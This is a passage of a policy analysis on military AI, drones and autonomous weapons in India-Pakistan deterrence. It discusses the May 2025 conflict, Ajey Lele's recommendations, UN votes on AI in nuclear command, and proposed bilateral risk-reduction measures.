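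Heavier reliance on nuclear threats would be Pakistan's cheapest response and its most dangerous. Mirza and Mujahid neither recommend nor predict it, but it would be a natural reaction to one of their fears. They describe India's swarm drones as able to attack any target, "specifically nuclear delivery vehicles". Joshi says that what appears to be the same system is a weapon against tanks, artillery and bunkers. Both descriptions may be fair, because once Pakistan moved its short-range Nasr missiles to the front, at least some of their launchers would be within the swarm's reach. Even if India bought the drones for a conventional battle, Pakistan could not safely assume that India would not use them against its nuclear launchers. Pakistan might therefore disperse the launchers or threaten to use them earlier in a crisis.

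Indian writers reply that AI strengthens conventional deterrence. Joshi wants India to develop selected capabilities that can "deter coercion", mainly with China in mind. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, argues that the fighting of May 2025 moved India towards deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that an attack will fail instead of threatening to punish it afterwards. This argument is reasonable for Pakistani attacks, but Mirza and Mujahid worry about Indian ones. They think AI could strengthen India's belief that it can fight and win a limited war without provoking a nuclear response. Good air defences would add to that belief by reducing the damage from Pakistan's retaliation.

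### AI and drones in May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 is the best available test of these arguments. It began after gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, on 22 April. Mirza and Mujahid call it the first drone war between India and Pakistan. They report that each side sent hundreds of drones to watch, to attack and to trigger the other's radars. They put Pakistan's total at 400 to 500. India's drones included Israeli Harops, which circle over an area until they find a target.

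Many drones follow preset routes or a pilot's commands, so using them does not necessarily mean using AI, for which there is less evidence. According to Joshi, the general who ran the Indian army's information systems during Operation Sindoor later said that AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and targeting. The tools he named included software for collating electronic intelligence and forecasting the weather. Mirza and Mujahid write only that "it is believed" that Pakistan's armed forces made effective use of cognitive electronic warfare. Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat but admits that little public data exists.

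In an interview for NDTV's *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars* (2026), Rana said misinformation was the biggest issue he had found in Operation Sindoor. It can overload commanders, and he wanted AI to help filter it. Such filtering would be useful in any crisis, though AI also makes convincing fakes easier to produce.

Sareen, a professor at an Indian business school, goes much further and writes that India's AI systems "proved pivotal" in speeding up decisions, limiting casualties and "avoiding uncontrolled escalation". Sareen bases this mainly on air defence. Two linked systems, the air force's IACCS and the army's Akashteer, combined data from radars, aircraft and satellites, ranked threats and recommended responses. Sareen says they cut reaction times from minutes to seconds and prevented escalation over misidentified aircraft.

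This is the closest documented example in South Asia to the autonomous defence Lele called for in 2019. Sareen describes a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, with the software carrying out engagements under supervision, but writes in another passage that human operators kept the final decision. It is therefore unclear how much of the decision-making was automated.

The evidence does not support a claim this large. Sareen interviewed six anonymous experts between 20 and 28 May, less than three weeks after the fighting stopped. Three were retired officers, one was an academic, and two were technologists working with start-ups that supply the military, who had an obvious interest in praising the technology. Sareen also draws on press coverage, company filings, government statements and the armed forces' social media posts. Sareen cites an Indian government press release and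 an Indian air power think tank for the statement that India intercepted every incoming munition. Sareen concedes that evidence linking AI to decisive outcomes "remains scant", which is hard to reconcile with "pivotal".

Other facts don't fit the claim well. Sareen reports no significant damage to India's air assets, but Mirza and Mujahid cite the Indian military chief's admission that India lost jets. Mirza and Mujahid accept Pakistan's count of six aircraft, including three French-built Rafales, about as readily as Sareen accepts Indian figures.

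Sareen names no incident in which software prevented an attack by recognising a harmless object. The fighting spread to airbases within days, and the Indian strikes that Sareen lists as successes include some near Pakistan's nuclear command centre. Pakistani leaders are unlikely to have seen those strikes as restrained. Writers from the two sides disagree about why the fighting ended, but neither explanation involves AI. Mirza and Mujahid credit American intervention, while Sareen says that Pakistan's military asked for a pause.

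A more modest version of Sareen's argument is plausible. Effective air defences reduce the damage a country suffers, and leaders with less damage to avenge may find it easier to stop. But radars and interceptors would have provided some of that protection without AI, and Sareen does not separate AI's contribution from theirs.

According to The Tribune, SIPRI found that the conflict pushed up India's military spending, which rose by 8.9 per cent in 2025, and that Pakistan's rose by 11 per cent, largely because of new orders. These totals do not show how much of the increases went to AI.

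## What Lele recommends for India and for international rules

Lele ends his October 2025 commentary with his clearest advice to India. He writes that algorithmic warfare is "here to stay", so India must "continue to invest robustly" in it, build its own capabilities, support research and keep its defence technology up to date as warfare changes. This is in line with the speech he was commenting on, in which Rajnath Singh urged Indian innovators to stop imitating others. Lele does not propose a budget, say which system to buy first or set a limit on what India should build.

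Lele made his other recommendation six years earlier, in the 2019 journal article. He writes that it is "high time" states developed norms for LAWS, and that rapid military progress may call for a treaty or multilateral regime to regulate them "or even prohibit them if needed". His reasons are legal and moral. An autonomous weapon may be unable to tell a civilian from a fighter, and it may be unclear who is to blame when it kills the wrong person. He compares this to a case in which a self-driving car drove too slowly on a highway and it was unclear who should get the ticket. He does not argue that a treaty would reduce the risk of nuclear war.

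### Investing while asking for rules

Lele never presents his recommendation for India alongside his recommendation for international rules. In 2025 he reports that "several voices" want international rules, without mentioning that he had been one of them. He also says such rules are unlikely soon because the major powers prefer to "wait and see" and will not commit themselves while the technology is still changing.

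That remark is the best argument for combining the two. If the United States, China and Russia will not accept limits yet, India would gain little safety by holding back alone, and it would have less to bargain with later. India did much the same with nuclear weapons, which it built while calling for global disarmament. But every government can reason this way, and investment by India, China and Pakistan gives each side a reason to keep waiting. By the time negotiations start, each country will also have companies and commanders who want to keep their systems.

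The two texts conflict more directly over research. In 2019 Lele wanted norms to constrain research and development as well as deployment, but in 2025 he wanted India to do more research. A treaty with different rules for different weapons could ease this conflict. Several states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. Missile interceptors, the autonomous weapons Lele defends most strongly, would probably remain legal, while drones that choose which people to kill might not. His recommendations are most consistent under such a treaty, though he does not propose one.

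### His articles in 2026

In *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by MP-IDSA on 1 January 2026, Lele and his colleague Meghna Pradhan advised India against pushing for binding rules on AI. They argued that strict rules would hold back innovation in developing countries and preserve rich countries' lead. They also feared that "responsible AI" could become an excuse for denying poorer countries the technology.

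Before the summit, Lele expected India to seek a non-binding declaration with as many signatories as possible, as he said in The Wire's *Can India Shape the Script of Global AI Governance*. He also thought progress on norms would be "slow, voluntary", according to MP-IDSA's *Ajey Lele's Article '4th Artificial Intelligence (AI) summit'* (2026), the institute's notice of his 15 February article.

After the summit, Lele wrote in The Wire on 23 February that India had persuaded 86 countries to sign the declaration and had presented the views of the Global South, the world's developing countries, to the companies and governments that dominate AI. But he said the declaration had no clear plan for funding, deadlines or monitoring, and ignored several risks, including LAWS. He called it "somewhat unrealistic" to expect everyone to comply voluntarily. He accepted that it might be too early for binding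 rules, but wanted India to lead the debate towards them.

Lele can forecast voluntary norms and still want binding ones. His January advice is harder to reconcile with his February article, because he does not explain why binding rules would no longer favour rich countries. Perhaps the weak declaration changed his mind. The binding framework he wanted in February was for AI in general, so the article is not quite a renewed call for a treaty on LAWS.

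In a 6 March article in The Wire on the war in Iran, Lele relays reports that the US military used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous targeting and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Lele sees a clear contradiction between that order and the military's continued use of Claude, although by his own account the order allowed six months to phase the products out.

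Lele sides with the company and finds it "heartening" that a private firm would stand up for ethical limits while, in his view, the United States and Israel used military AI without due diligence. He asks armed forces to adopt oversight, rigorous testing and ethical safeguards, and warns them against relying too heavily on untested systems.

Lele writes only that the US military "allegedly" used Claude. On Science Friday, an American radio programme, the journalist Karen Hao attributed similar claims to The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. Lele does not consider the criticism, reported by Coda Story, that Anthropic's limits still leave enormous room for abuse and that a human in the loop does not necessarily prevent mistakes. The criticism seems fair, because software that suggests targets for an officer to approve would not break a ban on autonomous targeting, even if the officer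 approved nearly all of them.

India also cannot rely on a company's ethical objections to limit how its military uses AI. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous targeting, but that objection weakens as the technology improves. If India builds its military AI at home, as Lele wants, no American supplier's terms will apply to it. The Indian government would have to write its own limits and enforce them on its own armed forces.

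### India's position on autonomous weapons

States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them, including India, can block a new agreement. According to MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, India holds that the existing laws of war apply to LAWS, that people must answer for what these weapons do, and that a binding treaty would be premature. It prefers a voluntary declaration based on eleven principles from 2019.

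The Government of India has also told the United Nations that any rules should cover the uses of military AI, not "the technology and its constituent components". Limits on research and development, which Lele suggested in 2019, would go against this policy.

According to MP-IDSA, Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's military modernisation lead India to keep its options open, and India fears rules that would lock in the advantage of more advanced states. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and out of the ban on anti-personnel mines because of its border with Pakistan. It joined the conventions against chemical and biological weapons, which ban those weapons for everyone.

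MP-IDSA lists Pakistan and China among about 30 states that support a complete ban on LAWS. China's support is narrower, since in 2018 it endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Pakistan has argued that unconstrained autonomy is destabilising and needs binding limits. A ban would also benefit Pakistan by restraining a richer rival. Lele's 2019 article is closer to Pakistan's official position on a treaty than to India's.

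India may find it harder to keep putting off a treaty. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft text of the CCW's expert group. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* gives 16 to 20 November as the dates of the next step, a review conference. In March, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the conference could open negotiations on a binding protocol, but that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if it failed to agree. India could not block a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but both India and China could refuse to join it.

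*A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, proposes something between a ban and a voluntary declaration. It recommends regulating lethal autonomous weapons by range, endurance and payload, limiting where and for how long they operate, and keeping them out of every country's nuclear force. These limits are much more specific than anything Lele recommends. Limits on range could matter on a crowded border, because a drone that flies 20 kilometres threatens the troops opposite, while one that flies 500 kilometres could threaten missile bases.

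### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. According to the United Nations record, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, while India, China and Pakistan abstained.

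The Permanent Mission of India to the UN gave India's reasons in *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025). India maintains that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it considers AI in nuclear command a complex subject that needs more discussion, partly because states do not agree on what some concepts mean. It also believes that AI could improve nuclear command, and it objects to stigmatising a whole technology.

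India's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the demand in the Assembly's resolution covers the whole system that informs and transmits that decision. India could let software judge whether an object on radar is a missile and still keep its promise, but its leaders would then be basing their decision on a machine's judgement.

Another explanation for India's vote, offered by Ballawar (2026) in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, is that India thought the resolution neglected the security of nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would fit India's record, but its diplomats did not mention it when they explained the vote. Ballawar also notes that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, repeated the promise that humans would make the decisions at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026.

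India did vote for a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and led to informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. India abstained on two paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), by its Permanent Mission to the UN, records its view that the laws of war, not human rights law, govern armed conflict.

On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told a General Assembly committee that India had co-sponsored those talks. She also said India had a domestic framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, whose principles include reliability, safety and transparency, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. MP-IDSA describes a Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) framework of this kind, which assesses military AI projects according to their risks.

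This framework is close to the testing and safeguards Lele asked for in March. It also matches the army's public position. In February, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of army staff, called for "institutionalised human control" over AI-enabled systems, according to PTI's *AI in Defence*. But DRDO also develops many of India's weapons, so it has written the test that its own products must pass. An outside body with the power to delay a system would make the framework more convincing.

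### Menon and Karnad on a nuclear pledge

In May 2023 Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general and former military adviser to India's National Security Council, proposed a more explicit promise in ThePrint's *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*, which is that India would not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. He also thought AI and other advances made it imperative to modernise India's arsenal. Bharat Express' *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch*, a loose rewrite of the article, adds that these technologies could threaten the survival of India's nuclear forces, on which its policy of no first use depends. It also describes nuclear weapons as political instruments with no military use. A country that holds them only for retaliation has little need for a machine that can launch them in seconds, so India would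 give up little by making the pledge.

Bharat Karnad, who helped draft India's nuclear doctrine, rejected the proposal within days in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*. He argued that AI was too new for anyone to know its military uses, that even China and the United States were avoiding hasty judgements, and that India should not give up leverage before acquiring it. He also thought Menon was exaggerating India's influence if he expected other countries to follow its example.

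Karnad supports this with India's nuclear history. India campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and signed the 1963 ban, which left it with more expensive underground tests. After its 1998 tests, it announced a voluntary moratorium although, in Karnad's view, its thermonuclear device had failed. He believes such moral gestures left India with an unproven weapon and less power than it could have had.

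The history is relevant, but it applies better to a broader proposal than the one in Menon's title. Karnad attacks the idea that AI should play no part in India's nuclear forces. A test moratorium stops a country from gathering data it may need, but a pledge against autonomous launch would still allow India to use AI for surveillance, maintenance or secure communications, and to learn from doing so.

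Karnad could still object that an automatic launch system might deter an enemy who hoped to kill India's leaders before they could retaliate. India could instead prepare for such an attack by giving surviving officials the authority to launch, which avoids the risk that a software fault starts a war. Karnad would have a stronger case if he doubted the pledge's effect on other countries, because no outsider can inspect the software and Pakistan would have little reason to believe India.

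The government has since said that humans would decide on nuclear use, as Menon wanted, but it has kept other uses of AI in nuclear command open, as Karnad would prefer. Lele does not discuss the dispute. In 2019 he insisted that militaries keep autonomous weapons under effective control, which fits Menon's pledge, and his call for investment fits Karnad's refusal to renounce AI altogether.

### Measures between India and Pakistan

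Khan thinks India and Pakistan could reduce the risks without a broad arms control agreement. Both could publicly affirm that people will keep control of nuclear launches. Although both abstained on resolution 80/23, they could still make this statement, since neither has shown support for letting machines make nuclear decisions. Lele's reasoning supports such a statement, which would not restrict any of the conventional systems he wants India to build.

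Khan also proposes a hotline for drone incidents. If a drone crossed the border, or an air defence system fired at the wrong object, officers could quickly explain what had happened and whether false signals had fooled the system. This proposal fits Lele's position best because it addresses two dangers he names, manipulation by an adversary and unintended escalation, without slowing any weapon down. It would only work if both sides used it promptly. India took two days to publicly acknowledge its accidental missile launch in March 2022, although the Indian and Pakistani armies already had a hotline.

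Lele's argument for split-second missile defence is harder to reconcile with Khan's "pause-and-verify" rules for air defences. Lele could probably still accept these rules, because they would not delay fire at targets that commanders had already approved.

Her last proposal is an informal understanding not to launch cyberattacks on networks close to nuclear command. Lele recognises that cyberattacks can kill, for example by opening a dam's gates to cause a flood, but he does not propose limits on them. The understanding would be difficult to apply, because military networks may carry both nuclear and ordinary traffic, and an intruder may not know that the network it has entered is used for nuclear command. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, under which they exchange lists of those sites every January. But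 a similar list of command networks would help an attacker find them.
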